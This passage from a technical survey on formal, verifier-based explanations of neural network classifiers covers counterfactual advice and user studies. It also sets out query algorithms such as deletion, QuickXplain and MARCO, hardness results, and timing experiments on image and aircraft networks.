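Suppose a bank's model would approve a loan if the applicant reported two more pets. Freiesleben uses this case as an example of an attack, but it is also an accurate and alarming fact about the model. Wachter and colleagues say an explanation can help someone understand a decision, contest it, or get a better one in future. The fact about pets serves the first two purposes well, but offering it as advice would encourage the applicant to lie.

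Their law school experiment is a more serious case. The two Black students both had below-average predictions, and their explanations changed their race to white as well as raising their exam scores. Nobody could follow that advice, but it is evidence that the prediction depended on race. Excluding race because it can't be changed would have hidden that dependence.

As Wachter and colleagues warn, the absence of race from an explanation proves much less than its presence. Even a full list of CXps could omit race. If a large enough change in exam score is sufficient on its own to change the prediction, then exam score and race together aren't subset-minimal, although race still affects how large the change must be.

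The strongest argument for reporting odd changes is that the model may rely on them. Freiesleben follows Ilyas and colleagues, who argued that adversarial examples come from patterns that predict the class but that people don't use. If that is right, an invisible change to an image correctly shows what the network relied on, and it confuses people because they rely on different patterns.

A rival view is that the search uses the wrong distance measure. Whether it does is a question of fact, as Freiesleben says, and a new definition won't settle it. Freiesleben doubts that distance is the whole answer, because many adversarial images look almost identical to the originals, so any sensible measure would count them as close.

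*Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2025) avoids imperceptible changes by attacking a compressed representation of the image instead of its pixels. This changes which inputs the search can reach, but the classifier stays the same. Altmeyer and colleagues point out that plausible counterfactuals can be generated even for a model that is highly vulnerable to implausible ones. An explanation may therefore look realistic because of the search program.

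One proposal is to change the model instead. Here, a counterfactual is faithful if it is consistent with what the model has learned about a class, and plausible if it is consistent with real data from that class. During training, the method generates counterfactuals and penalises the model when they differ from real examples of the target class. It also trains the model to resist the smaller changes made early in each search for a counterfactual.

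Across nine datasets, the average distance between faithful counterfactuals and real examples of the target class was about 16% lower than with ordinary training. The reduction was 59% on an artificial dataset of concentric circles and 6% on handwritten digits, and there was no significant effect on two datasets. Resistance to attacks also improved. The conflict between faithful and plausible explanations therefore depends partly on how the model was trained, but much of it remains because most of the reductions were modest.

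### Advising a person

An explanation has to meet further conditions to serve as advice. In one of Freiesleben's examples, a rejected applicant learns that she would have been approved with a salary €5,000 higher and one fewer outstanding loan. Five years later she has achieved both, but the bank rejects her again because she is older or because it has a new model. The explanation was true of the original model and input, with everything else unchanged, and a CXp is limited in the same way.

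Wachter and colleagues defend treating features as independent in counterfactual explanations. People can use these explanations to check their records for errors, and an error in one entry needn't affect the others. Wachter and colleagues also consider accurate causal models very hard to build and to explain to the public. Their defence is good when the explanation is used to contest a decision, but weaker when it is used as advice, because changing one feature can change another. For example, a person who spends years gaining a qualification also gets older.

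Requiring the closest counterfactual makes advice more fragile. In the four-feature classifier, (−0.25, 1, 1, 1) has a score of exactly 0, so raising any feature slightly restores class 1. A change is more likely to last if it goes further past the boundary, as some attackers' changes do. The conjunctive counterfactuals described earlier also help because they let the unlisted features vary, but they can't protect against a new model.

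Advice also has to avoid features that people can't change. When Altmeyer and colleagues protected such features during training, the distance to a counterfactual that left them unchanged fell by 18% on average, though it rose by 18% on credit card data and by 35% on handwritten digits. They suggest that plausible changes have to be larger there, and that small changes had been enough to fool the ordinary digit classifier.

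None of this conflicts with the case for reporting odd changes. The pet example explains the model well but is bad advice to an applicant, so a dispute about whether it counts as an explanation is mostly about whether the word should cover describing a model or advising the person affected.

### What people think of counterfactuals

Experiments can test whether people find close counterfactuals or realistic ones better. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (Liedeker, Ell and colleagues, 2026), 167 people each rated 12 of 85 counterfactuals, which explained predictions about poisonous mushrooms, obesity levels and heart disease. Participants judged whether each counterfactual was understandable, plausible, detailed enough and satisfying, and whether the model's prediction was accurate. The researchers compared these ratings with seven standard measures,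 including the number of changed features, the distance from the original input and the distance from real data.

Across all 85 explanations, those three measures had almost no correlation with the combined rating (below 0.1 in absolute value). The only significant correlation, 0.31, was for a measure of how much closer the new input was to its own class than to any other. Among the mushroom explanations, the number and size of the changes correlated negatively with several ratings (−0.38 to −0.64), but among the heart disease explanations, no measure had a significant correlation.

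Liedeker and colleagues conclude that people preferred fewer and smaller changes for mushrooms. Participants answered on a scale from 1 ("definitely yes") to 4 ("definitely no"), so this conclusion holds only if the researchers reversed the scale before the analysis. The overall correlations are weak whichever way the scale runs.

With 25 to 30 explanations per subject, the study could reliably detect only large correlations. All its counterfactuals came from one method designed to keep them close to typical members of the target class, so the study couldn't compare realistic counterfactuals with ones that look like attacks.

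In a 2022 study that Liedeker and colleagues cite, Kuhl and colleagues compared closest counterfactuals with plausible ones and found that people learned better from the closest ones in an abstract task. This suggests that realism doesn't always help understanding, but people doing an abstract task have little everyday knowledge to help them recognise an unrealistic case.

Domnich, Veski and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities*, used people's judgements instead of computed measures. They analysed ratings from 206 people, who scored 30 counterfactual scenarios on overall satisfaction and seven other qualities, including feasibility, trust and completeness. Liedeker and colleagues take these results to show that satisfaction depends on several such qualities together. People's judgements of feasibility may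 therefore matter even if distance from the training data is a poor measure of it. Researchers cannot tell from ratings whether a loan applicant who follows the advice later gets the loan. They would have to follow real applicants over time to find out.

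## Algorithms that compute explanations from robustness queries

The explanations can be computed with arithmetic alone for a linear classifier, but for a neural network, a program finds them by sending a verifier a series of robustness queries. In each query, the program fixes some features at their values in the input v, and the verifier searches for an adversarial example within distance ε of v that changes only the other features.

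### What the verifier must offer

Huang and Marques-Silva set three requirements for the verifier. It must let the user fix chosen features. It must be sound, meaning that every adversarial example it reports lies in the ball and has a different class from the input. It must also be complete, meaning that it reports an adversarial example whenever one exists.

The first two requirements are easy to meet. The user can fix a feature by narrowing its permitted range to the single value vi, and can check any reported example by running the classifier on it. Completeness takes the most computation.

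With ten classes, one query consists of up to nine checks, one for each class that might overtake class c. Wu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, check the classes in descending order of their score at v, starting with the runner-up. They use this order because a small change to the input is most likely to produce the runner-up class, and a single adversarial example settles the query.

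### Deletion, with one query per feature

The simplest way to find an AXp is called deletion. The program starts with every feature fixed and goes through them in some order:

1. Free the next feature, along with those already freed.
2. Send the verifier a query.
3. If the verifier proves that there is no adversarial example, leave the feature free. If it finds one, fix the feature again permanently.

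At every stage, the fixed features form a weak AXp. This is true at the start, when all features are fixed, and it remains true because the program leaves a feature free only after proving that doing so allows no adversarial example. The final set is also subset-minimal. If the program kept feature i fixed, then freeing i allowed an adversarial example at that point. The program has only freed more features since then, so freeing i at the end would still allow the same example.

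Deletion needs exactly m queries for m features. The table shows the four queries for the four-feature classifier at v = (1,1,1,1), with the ℓ∞ norm and ε = 1. The features have weights 4, 3, 2 and 1, and an adversarial example exists when the weights of the free features add up to at least 5.

| Order | First query | Second query | Third query | Fourth query | AXp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | free 1: sum 4, leave 1 free | free 1, 2: sum 7, fix 2 | free 1, 3: sum 6, fix 3 | free 1, 4: sum 5, fix 4 | {2,3,4} |
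| 4, 3, 2, 1 | free 4: sum 1, leave 4 free | free 4, 3: sum 3, leave 3 free | free 4, 3, 2: sum 6, fix 2 | free 4, 3, 1: sum 7, fix 1 | {1,2} |

Both answers are correct AXps, but the second is smaller. Freeing feature 1 first used 4 of the margin of 5, which left too little to free any other feature. Freeing the least sensitive features first leaves more of the margin for later features.

Deletion can produce any AXp if it tests the features outside that AXp first. Some order therefore gives a minimum-size AXp, but finding that order is as hard as finding the AXp, so programs estimate a good order instead. In *VeriX*, Wu and colleagues ranked pixels by how much the network's confidence changed when they set a pixel to zero or inverted it. For each image, they compared this order with 100 random ones, and it almost always gave a smaller explanation.

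The 2024 paper by Wu and colleagues uses ε to choose the order in which features are freed. Its method lets one feature at a time move by up to ε, computes a lower bound on the network's score for class c, and frees the features with the highest bounds first. For a convolutional network that classifies traffic signs, this reduced the average explanation from 569 pixels to 356.

Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026), in *FAME*, object that this is circular, because choosing a good order requires knowing which features matter, and the explanation is supposed to reveal that. Deletion returns an AXp in any order, so the result is still correct, but its size depends partly on how well the order was guessed.

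### The mirror procedure for a contrastive explanation

To find a CXp, the program first sends a query with every feature free. If the verifier proves that no adversarial example exists, there is no CXp and the program stops. Otherwise, the program tries fixing the features one at a time. A feature stays fixed if an adversarial example still exists. If the verifier proves that none does, the program frees that feature permanently.

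In the four-feature classifier with the order 1, 2, 3, 4:

- Fixing 1 leaves {2,3,4} free, with a sum of 6, so 1 stays fixed.
- Fixing 2 as well leaves {3,4}, with a sum of 3, so 2 becomes free again.
- Fixing 3 leaves {2,4}, with a sum of 4, so 3 becomes free again.
- Fixing 4 leaves {2,3}, with a sum of 5, so 4 stays fixed.

The result is the CXp {2,3}. Starting with the least sensitive features helps here too. At a radius of 2, the feature order 1, 2, 3, 4 gives {3,4}, while the order 4, 3, 2, 1 gives {1}.

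If the opening query returns an adversarial example, the features it changes form a weak CXp, so the program can start from those features and ignore the rest. If the verifier returned (0, 0, 0.5, 1), for example, feature 4 would need no query. Izza and Marques-Silva used this shortcut in *Efficient Contrastive Explanations on Demand* to discard up to 60% of the pixels in images of handwritten digits, but hardly any in images of traffic signs, where the first adversarial example changed almost every pixel. The program can also discard features later in the search, whenever a new adversarial example leaves some of the free features unchanged.

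### Testing several features at once

Deletion takes 784 queries for an image of 784 pixels, even if the explanation contains only ten pixels. Several methods use fewer queries by testing groups of features.

Freeing a group of features requires a query in which all of them are free at once, because features that pass separate tests may change the class when freed together. In the four-feature classifier at ε = 1, the verifier would prove that each feature can be free on its own, but freeing all four changes the class.

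Wu and colleagues use binary search. Their program splits the ordered list of features in half and checks with one query whether it can free the whole first half. If it can, that query has replaced many. If not, the program splits that half again. It then treats the second half the same way. The result is the same as deletion would give with the same ordering. Two queries are enough when the ball contains no adversarial example. When every feature belongs to the explanation, their formula gives about 1.5 queries per feature, which makes the method slower than deletion.

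Long runs of unneeded features tend to come early in a well-chosen order, so De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban switch to testing features one by one as soon as a query about a single feature fails. They also give each group query only a tenth of the usual time limit, because queries about large groups usually fail.

QuickXplain, which Ulrich Junker published in 2004 for finding conflicts among constraints, also works by splitting a set in half. In the version by Wu and colleagues, the program queries whether it can free the first half of the features, and if not, whether it can free the second. If either query succeeds, it frees that half and continues with the other. If both fail, the explanation must include features from each half, so the program searches the first half with the second fixed, then searches the second with only the features it kept from the first fixed.

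For the four-feature classifier with the order 4, 3, 2, 1, QuickXplain frees features 4 and 3 in one query. It then finds that it can free neither 2 nor 1, so it returns the explanation {1,2} after three queries instead of four. For 784 features, QuickXplain uses between 10 queries, when the explanation needs none of the features, and 1,566, when all are needed.

With the same order, QuickXplain can find a smaller explanation than deletion, but the advantage depends on how good the order is. On one traffic-sign network, it reduced the average explanation from 529 pixels to 485 with the older ranking. With the ranking based on ε, the two methods' averages differed by less than one pixel.

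Dichotomic search looks for one member of the explanation at a time. Izza and colleagues describe it using the term "transition feature" for a feature that allows an adversarial example when freed and prevents it when fixed. The program keeps a set S of features already found and an ordered list of candidates. It uses binary search to find the shortest initial part of the list that guarantees class c when fixed together with S. The last feature in that part is a transition feature, so the program adds it to S. It then frees everything after that feature and repeats the search on the candidates before it.

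With the order 1, 2, 3, 4, fixing {1,2} guarantees the class in the four-feature classifier but fixing {1} does not, so feature 2 is a transition feature and the program frees 3 and 4. Fixing {2} alone does not guarantee the class, so the program adds feature 1 and returns {1,2} after three queries. This method keeps features from the front of the list, so the most sensitive ones should come first, which is the opposite of the best order for deletion.

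Each binary search takes about log₂ m queries, so an explanation of k features takes about k log₂ m. For 784 pixels, log₂ m is about 9.6. By this estimate, dichotomic search needs fewer queries than deletion only when the explanation has fewer than about 82 pixels, or 10% of the image. The true break-even point is somewhat higher because the list shrinks during the search, so later binary searches need fewer queries. Izza and colleagues report that AXps often contain as many as 65–75% of the features, and deletion is likely to need fewer queries for explanations that large.

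Wu and colleagues criticise dichotomic search for returning to the beginning of the list after each transition feature, which repeats work that their binary search avoids. Dichotomic search suits CXps better than AXps, since CXps can be much smaller. For a CXp, it finds the shortest initial part of the list whose features, when free to change, allow an adversarial example.

Bassan and Katz (2022), in *Towards Formal XAI*, reduce m itself by treating a bundle of related features, such as a block of neighbouring pixels, as one feature. The resulting explanation still guarantees the class, but some features in a bundle may be unnecessary.

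### Running queries in parallel

In deletion, each query depends on the previous answer, so extra processors can't help much. Izza and colleagues' method, SwiftXplain, speeds up dichotomic search by testing many cut-off points in the list at once. With 30 processors and 784 pixels, the first round tests cut-offs 26 pixels apart, and the second tests every position within the remaining interval. These two rounds replace about ten consecutive queries.

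Many of these queries can stop early. If fixing the first 260 pixels guarantees the class, then so does fixing the first 286, and the program cancels that query. Likewise, an adversarial example found with the first 260 pixels fixed is still valid when only the first 234 are fixed, so that query can stop too.

When few candidates remain, SwiftXplain switches to a feature-disjunction check. It uses q processors to test q candidates in parallel, checking whether each can be freed while the other candidates stay fixed. If every query returns an adversarial example, all q features belong to the explanation, and the program fixes them together. If some queries return none, the program frees only one of the corresponding features, chosen at random, because freeing two together might change the class.

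If features 3 and 4 of the four-feature classifier are already free, two processors can test features 1 and 2 at the same time. Both queries find adversarial examples, so one round proves that {1,2} is an AXp. If all four features were still fixed, four processors would find that each could be freed on its own, but the round would free only one.

The check therefore saves the most work when nearly all the remaining candidates belong to the explanation. Boumazouza and colleagues describe the same asymmetry, in which a program can test features separately and then add the necessary ones to the explanation together, but cannot free features together after separate tests.

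SwiftCXp, from *Efficient Contrastive Explanations on Demand*, finds CXps by the same two techniques with the roles reversed. Each processor frees a different initial part of the list, and the program looks for the shortest part that allows an adversarial example. The paper's pseudocode mistakenly selects the parts that allow none, but its text describes this step correctly. In the feature-disjunction check, each query fixes one candidate and leaves the others free. If no query finds an adversarial example, every candidate tested is necessary.

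For CXps, a more expressive query could check every feature in a weak CXp Y at once. The verifier would look for an adversarial example that leaves at least one feature in Y unchanged. If none exists, Y is subset-minimal, and any example it finds gives a smaller weak CXp. Researchers call this the clause D method. It doesn't work for AXps, because each feature in an AXp needs its own adversarial example to show that it is necessary.

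### Listing every explanation

Checking whether a protected feature such as race appears in any explanation may require listing all the explanations. The usual method for listing them is MARCO, an algorithm for analysing inconsistent formulas, which Izza and Marques-Silva adapt to distance-restricted explanations.

It combines the verifier with a SAT solver, a program that decides whether some choice of true-or-false values satisfies a logical formula. Marques-Silva notes that these solvers routinely handle formulas with millions of variables. Here there is one variable per feature, which is true if the feature is free. The program repeats these steps:

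1. The SAT solver proposes which features to free and which to fix, within the constraints collected so far.
2. The verifier answers a robustness query for that choice.
3. If there is an adversarial example, the free features form a weak CXp. The program reduces it to a CXp, reports it, and adds the constraint that at least one of its features must be fixed.
4. If there is none, the fixed features form a weak AXp. The program reduces it to an AXp, reports it, and adds the constraint that at least one of its features must be free.

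The algorithm stops when no choice of features to fix satisfies all the constraints. For the four-feature classifier at ε = 1, the first proposal might free all four features, which reduces to the CXp {2,3}. Every later proposal must then fix at least one of features 2 and 3. A later proposal that fixes features 1 and 2 yields the AXp {1,2}, after which every proposal must also free at least one of those two features. No proposals remain after the algorithm has found three AXps and four CXps.

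The list is complete because of the duality between the two kinds of explanation. Suppose the program stopped without finding some AXp X. Fixing the features in X and freeing all the others would satisfy every constraint from CXps, since X shares a feature with each CXp, and every constraint from AXps, since X contains no other AXp. The SAT solver would therefore still have a solution, so the program would not have stopped. The same argument applies to missed CXps.

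Each round reports a new explanation, so the number of rounds grows with the number of explanations, which may be exponential in the number of features. A user can stop at any time and keep the explanations found so far.

### Searching for the smallest explanation

Izza and Marques-Silva directly encode the search for a minimum-size CXp for classifiers that can be written as logical constraints. The solver must find an input x in the ball that has a different class from v and agrees with v on as many features as possible. The features on which x and v differ form a minimum-size CXp.

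The printed constraint is κ(x) = c, but it should be κ(x) ≠ c. With the printed constraint, the best solution is always v itself, because v has class c and no feature needs to change. The encoding would therefore return the empty set for every instance.

The alternative needs only robustness queries and a solver for hitting sets. To find a minimum-size AXp:

1. Choose a smallest set X that shares a feature with every CXp found so far.
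2. Query whether fixing X guarantees class c.
3. If it does, stop. If not, reduce the free features to a new CXp, add it to the collection and return to step 1.

The final X is a minimum-size AXp because every AXp must hit every CXp, and no set smaller than X hits all the CXps in the collection. In the four-feature classifier, the search starts with the empty set and might find the CXp {2,3}. It could then try {2} and find {1,4}, try {2,4} and find {1,3}, and finally try {1,2}, which guarantees the class.

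Swapping the roles of AXps and CXps gives a search for a minimum-size CXp. Izza and Marques-Silva's published pseudocode for this version has no instruction to stop when the search succeeds, so it would repeat the same query forever.

Bassan and Katz approximate the smallest AXp and bound how much larger their result can be. While one process runs deletion, another looks for all CXps with one or two features. Every AXp contains the feature in each single-feature CXp and at least one feature from each two-feature CXp, so these CXps set a lower limit on its size. If deletion finds an AXp of seven features and the lower limit is five, the AXp is at most 7/5 times the minimum size.

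For the four-feature classifier, the lower limit is two, so {1,2} has the minimum size and {2,3,4} is at most 1.5 times the minimum size. An image of 784 pixels has 306,936 pairs, but each query leaves only two pixels free, so it is much easier than the later queries in deletion.

### How hard each task is

These algorithms count queries, but a single query can itself be very hard. For networks of ReLU units, the worst-case difficulty of each task is as follows:

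| Task | Difficulty for ReLU networks |
|---|---|
| Decide whether a set is a weak CXp | NP-complete |
| Decide whether a set is a weak AXp | coNP-complete |
| Find one AXp or one CXp | about m queries of the kinds above |
| Decide whether some CXp has at most k features | NP-complete |
| Decide whether some AXp has at most k features | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

A problem is in NP if a computer can quickly check evidence for a "yes" answer, and in coNP if it can quickly check evidence for a "no". "Complete" means that the problem is among the hardest in its class. An adversarial example is evidence that a set of features is a weak CXp and that the remaining features are not a weak AXp. In their paper on neural additive models, Bassan and colleagues show that queries over a ball of radius ε are in NP by treating them as cases of the known problem of whether a network can reach a given set of outputs.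 The coNP result comes from *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020).

The last two rows differ because one input can prove that a small CXp exists, whereas proving that a small AXp exists means showing that there is a small set of features such that all inputs agreeing with v on that set have class c. Problems that combine "there is" with "for all" in this way make up the class Σ₂ᵖ, which researchers believe is harder than NP.

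Both the 2020 paper and *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) prove that finding a minimum-size AXp is this hard for neural networks. The 2025 paper adds that the problem drops to NP-complete if each free feature can take only one alternative value, because a candidate set of fixed features can then be checked by running the network once.

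The difficulty of finding a minimum-size AXp depends on the type of classifier. The 2020 paper shows that the problem is easy for a single-layer perceptron, which is a linear classifier like the four-feature example. For decision trees, it is NP-complete.

Approximating the smallest sufficient set is also hard. In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan and colleagues consider sufficient sets whose guarantee only has to hold with a chosen probability when the free features take values from a dataset. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find such a set within any bounded factor of the minimum size for a neural network, even if the dataset has one entry. The ratio of 7/5 in Bassan and Katz's example doesn't contradict this, because their method uses NP-complete queries and the ratio is known only after it has run.

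Marques-Silva argues that theoretical hardness is a poor predictor of difficulty in practice, citing the success of SAT solvers. That success supports the use of MARCO, whose SAT problems are usually the easy part of the computation. It is weaker evidence that the robustness queries are practical, since they often run out of time on large networks.

### Timeouts and failed attacks

Proving that a set of k features is an AXp takes one proof that fixing those features guarantees the class, and k adversarial examples, each showing that one of the features cannot be dropped. Proving that the set is a CXp takes one adversarial example, which shows that the class can change when those features are free to vary, and k proofs, each showing that the class cannot change if one of them is fixed. When a query goes unanswered, what is still known about the explanation depends on which proof or example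 is missing.

Huang and Marques-Silva treat a timeout during deletion as if the verifier had found an adversarial example, and keep the feature fixed. The result is still a weak AXp, because the program frees a feature only after the verifier proves that no adversarial example exists, but it may contain unneeded features. For example, if the program tests the features of the four-feature classifier in the order 4, 3, 2, 1 and the first query times out, it keeps feature 4 fixed, frees feature 3, and ends with {1,2,4}. Fixing these three features guarantees class 1, but feature 4 is unnecessary.

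If the timeout occurs on the second query instead, the program keeps feature 3, frees feature 2 and returns {1,3}, which happens to be an AXp. The user can't tell this from the run, because it found no adversarial example showing that feature 3 is needed. Repeating the unanswered query at the end may produce one, since more features are free by then, which makes adversarial examples easier to find. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban propose an alternative, which is to report undecided features separately.

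If every query times out, deletion returns all the features, which is correct but useless. The search for a CXp returns nothing in that case, because it needs an adversarial example before it can report a weak CXp. Once it has found an adversarial example, it can safely leave a feature free when a query times out. The result is then a weak CXp, together with an input that anyone can check.

Timeouts affect MARCO more. If the verifier can't answer a query, the program can't determine whether the proposal contains a CXp or an AXp. It can exclude that proposal and continue, but the final list may then be incomplete.

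A successful attack can replace a call to the verifier. It establishes a weak CXp without a proof, and during deletion it shows that the feature under test must stay fixed. Boumazouza and colleagues use attacks this way to confirm many necessary features at once, and run the verifier only on the features that the attacks left undecided.

A failed attack does not justify freeing a feature. Suppose a program runs deletion on the four-feature classifier in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, but tests a thousand random points instead of making each query. It correctly frees feature 1. With features 1 and 2 free, about 4% of the points change the class, and with 1 and 3 free about 1.6% do, so the program almost certainly keeps 2 and 3. With features 1 and 4 free, only the exact point (0,1,1,0) changes the class. The random search misses it, so the program wrongly frees feature 4 and reports {2,3}.

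That set is smaller than the correct answer, {2,3,4}, so it would look like a better explanation, but its guarantee is false. A timeout handled safely can only make an AXp too large, but mistaking a failed attack for a proof can make it too small, with no sign of the error in the output.

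## Timing experiments on small networks

The time needed to explain a decision depends on how many robustness queries the program sends and how long the verifier takes to answer each one. The main measurements on small networks come from papers published between 2019 and 2024, so the times below reflect the verifiers and computers of those years.

### The early limit of about 20 units

Ignatiev and colleagues' first method for neural networks had no distance limit, so every query covered the whole input space. The method translates the network into linear constraints. *Slice and Explain* (2026) describes this translation as giving each ReLU a binary variable that records whether the unit outputs zero. Twenty units allow 2^20, or about a million, combinations of these variables, and each additional unit doubles the number.

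According to Wu and colleagues, the networks in that early work had a single hidden layer of 15 or 20 units and distinguished only two handwritten digits. In 2023, Huang and Marques-Silva still put the practical limit at about 20 ReLUs.

A solver doesn't have to try every combination. If it can show that a unit's input is always positive or always negative, the unit is linear and its binary variable is fixed. This happens more often in a small ball, where the inputs vary too little to switch many units on or off. A distance limit therefore makes each query easier but also weakens the guarantee.

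### Aircraft networks with five inputs

Huang and Marques-Silva tested their method on the 45 ACAS Xu networks, aircraft collision-avoidance networks that researchers often use to test verifiers. Each network has five inputs, five classes and 300 ReLUs in six hidden layers. They picked three random points for each network and used deletion to compute two AXps for each point, one at ε = 0.05 and one at ε = 0.1. Each AXp took five queries to the verifier, Marabou, with a limit of 4,800 seconds per query.

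Their run-by-run results give these figures for the 135 points:

| | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Median time | 27 s | 494 s |
| Longest time | 17,220 s | 16,505 s |
| Runs with an unanswered query | 6 | 29 |
| Empty explanations | 63 | 30 |

Doubling the radius made the median run about 18 times longer. Huang and Marques-Silva point out that freeing more features also slows the verifier, because both changes enlarge the space it has to search. The class changed easily in some of the fastest runs. One explanation that contained all five features took only 1.8 seconds, because the verifier quickly found an adversarial example for every query.

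Two entries for the same point on one of the networks can't both be right. The explanation is empty at ε = 0.1 but has two features at ε = 0.05. An empty explanation at 0.1 means there is no adversarial example within 0.1. There is then none within 0.05 either, so the explanation at 0.05 should also be empty.

Huang and Marques-Silva describe the step from about 20 units to 300 as an improvement of more than an order of magnitude. But they also changed the verifier, the number of inputs and the question, and they did not run the older method on the same networks. It is therefore unclear how much of the gain came from better robustness tools and how much from asking only about a small ball. Almost half of the runs at the smaller radius only proved local robustness, which takes one query instead of five. The experiment also used only five inputs, so it avoided the main difficulty of explaining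 an image, which is the number of queries.

### Images with hundreds of pixels

In *VeriX*, Wu and colleagues applied deletion to images, again with Marabou, and allowed 300 seconds per check. The images were handwritten digits (MNIST) with 784 pixels each and traffic signs (GTSRB) with 1,024. Each pixel could change by up to 5% of its range for digits and 0.5% for signs. They compared the results with those of Anchors and LIME, two widely used explanation programs that don't prove anything about the network.

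| Method | Digits: average size and time | Signs: average size and time |
|---|---|---|
| VeriX, least sensitive pixels first | 181 pixels, 175 s | 357 pixels, 854 s |
| VeriX, random order | 294 pixels, 157 s | 384 pixels, 814 s |
| VeriX, least sensitive first, incomplete verifier | 331 pixels, 106 s | 385 pixels, 858 s |
| Anchors | 495 pixels, 13 s | 558 pixels, 26 s |
| LIME | 433 pixels, 9 s | 453 pixels, 8 s |

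Testing the least sensitive pixels first made the explanations for digits 39% smaller and added 11% to the running time. For signs, it made the explanations only 7% smaller and added 5% to the running time.

The incomplete verifier, DeepPoly, computes bounds without splitting the problem into cases. For digits, it saved time but nearly doubled the size of the explanation, because VeriX has to keep every pixel that the verifier can't prove irrelevant. For signs, it made little difference to time or explanation size. Wu and colleagues explain that the radius for signs was so small that simple bounds were usually enough to settle the query.

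They also tested the Anchors explanations by keeping the pixels in each explanation and overlaying them on other images. Only 37 of 100 digit explanations and 15 of 100 sign explanations preserved the class in all 1,000 overlays. The same comparison lists VeriX at 100%, but that figure comes from its proof, which covers only changes of 5% or 0.5% per pixel. The proof doesn't cover replacing the rest of the image, which is a far larger change. The comparison shows that Anchors explanations are often insufficient, but not that VeriX explanations would survive the same test.

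The type of network had a much larger effect on time than the order of the pixels. In a dense network, every unit feeds into every unit of the next layer, while a convolutional network applies the same small filters across the whole image. These are the average times per explanation when each pixel could move by 3%:

| Images | Dense | Larger dense | Convolutional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 161 s | 616 s | 4,957 s |
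| Taxiway photographs | 115 s | 387 s | 8,815 s |
| Traffic signs | 675 s | 1,830 s | 12,935 s |

The taxiway network estimates an aircraft's distance from the centreline, so its explanations guarantee that the estimate stays within a set tolerance. The average check took under three seconds on all nine networks, but total times reached hours because every pixel requires a query, and a query often requires several checks.

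Even the smallest average in these results, 181 pixels, is almost a quarter of a digit image. The size and time measurements don't show whether a person learns anything from a list that long.

### Small contrastive explanations as a lower bound

Bassan and Katz used contrastive explanations with one or two features to measure how much the explanations found by deletion could exceed the minimum size.

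An AXp must contain at least one feature from each of these CXps, so it has at least s + t features, where s is the number of one-feature CXps and t is the smallest number of features needed to hit every two-feature CXp. No feature counts toward both s and t, because CXps are subset-minimal, so a two-feature CXp cannot contain a one-feature CXp.

In the four-feature classifier at an ℓ∞ radius of 2, the CXps are {1}, {2} and {3,4}. The lower bound on AXp size is 2 + 1 = 3, which is the size of the AXps {1,2,3} and {1,2,4}. At a radius of 0.5, the only CXp contains all four features, so the lower bound is 0, although the smallest AXp has one feature.

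The bound is therefore most useful when changing one or two features can often change the class. It suits the explanations Bassan and Katz computed, which have no distance limit, so a pixel can go from black to white. It would probably be of little use for an image whose pixels can each change by only a few percent.

Finding t is a minimum vertex cover problem, which is itself NP-hard, so Bassan and Katz used a fast greedy method. The standard version picks any two-feature CXp that contains none of the features collected so far, adds both its features to the collection, and repeats. Every AXp needs at least one feature from each CXp picked, and these CXps share no features, so the number picked is a valid lower bound on t. The number of features collected is twice as large and may exceed t. In the four-feature classifier at a radius of 1, picking {1,4} and then {2,3} gives the exact value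 of 2. Picking {1,2} first hits all the other CXps and gives a bound of only 1.

Bassan and Katz trained two networks with 784 inputs and 40 hidden units, one for digits and one for pictures of clothing. They used the 100 images from each dataset that the network was least confident about, and allowed an hour per image on a single core. They also tried explaining the images in bundles of pixels.

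| | Digits | Clothing |
|---|---|---|
| Runs finished within an hour | 16% | 100% |
| Average time | 3,265 s | 141 s |
| Size of explanation ÷ lower bound | 1.61 | 1.23 |
| Average time with bundles | 115 s | 120 s |
| Size ÷ lower bound with bundles | 5.13 | 1.62 |

On average, the digit explanations were at most 1.61 times the minimum size. Most of these runs had not finished, so their explanations were weak AXps that might still have shrunk. For clothing, the paper's text gives a ratio of 1.19 instead of 1.23. An explanation can have a ratio close to 1 and still be large. Bassan and Katz report that the clothing network, which was less accurate, tended to have larger explanations than the digit network.

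Bundles made every run finish, but for digits the explanation could be about five times the minimum size in pixels. Part of that gap may come from a weaker lower bound, because a bundle that can change the class on its own proves only that at least one of its pixels is needed.

For comparison, Bassan and Katz reimplemented the 2019 approach with the same verifier. On digits, their own program settled the status of 40.4% more pixels within the hour and produced explanations that were 9.7% smaller. The technique that helped most in settling pixels reused adversarial examples. When the verifier finds one, the program sets the freed pixels to their values in that example and then tests the remaining pixels one at a time. If changing one more pixel still gives a different class, that pixel must stay in the explanation. These queries are fast because only one pixel is free.

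Even with these improvements, 84% of the digit runs on a network with 40 hidden units were unfinished after an hour. The images were deliberately difficult, so typical ones might take less time. Still, the result suggests that scaling to much larger networks depended on the distance limit as well as on better algorithms.

### Sixty cores instead of two

Izza and colleagues tested SwiftXplain, which sends many queries at once, on 25 random images for each of six networks. They used the MN-BaB verifier because Marabou could not handle the larger networks. SwiftXplain ran on 60 processor cores, while the sequential methods, deletion and dichotomic search, ran on two. Each run had a four-hour limit.

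| Network | ε | Average AXp | Deletion | Dichotomic search | SwiftXplain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signs, dense | 0.02 | 447 pixels | 63 s | 276 s | 12 s |
| Signs, small convolutional | 0.003 | 313 pixels | 65 s | 243 s | 16 s |
| Signs, convolutional | 0.003 | 174 pixels | none finished | none finished | 4,449 s |
| Digits, small dense | 0.025 | 180 pixels | 220 s | 117 s | 85 s |
| Digits, dense | 0.08 | 229 pixels | 151 s | 198 s | 137 s |
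| Digits, small convolutional | 0.08 | 116 pixels | none finished | none finished | 5,133 s |

In the tests where deletion finished, SwiftXplain used 30 times as many cores and was 1.1 to 5.2 times as fast. On the dense digit network, it finished 14 seconds sooner but reserved about 27 times as much processor time.

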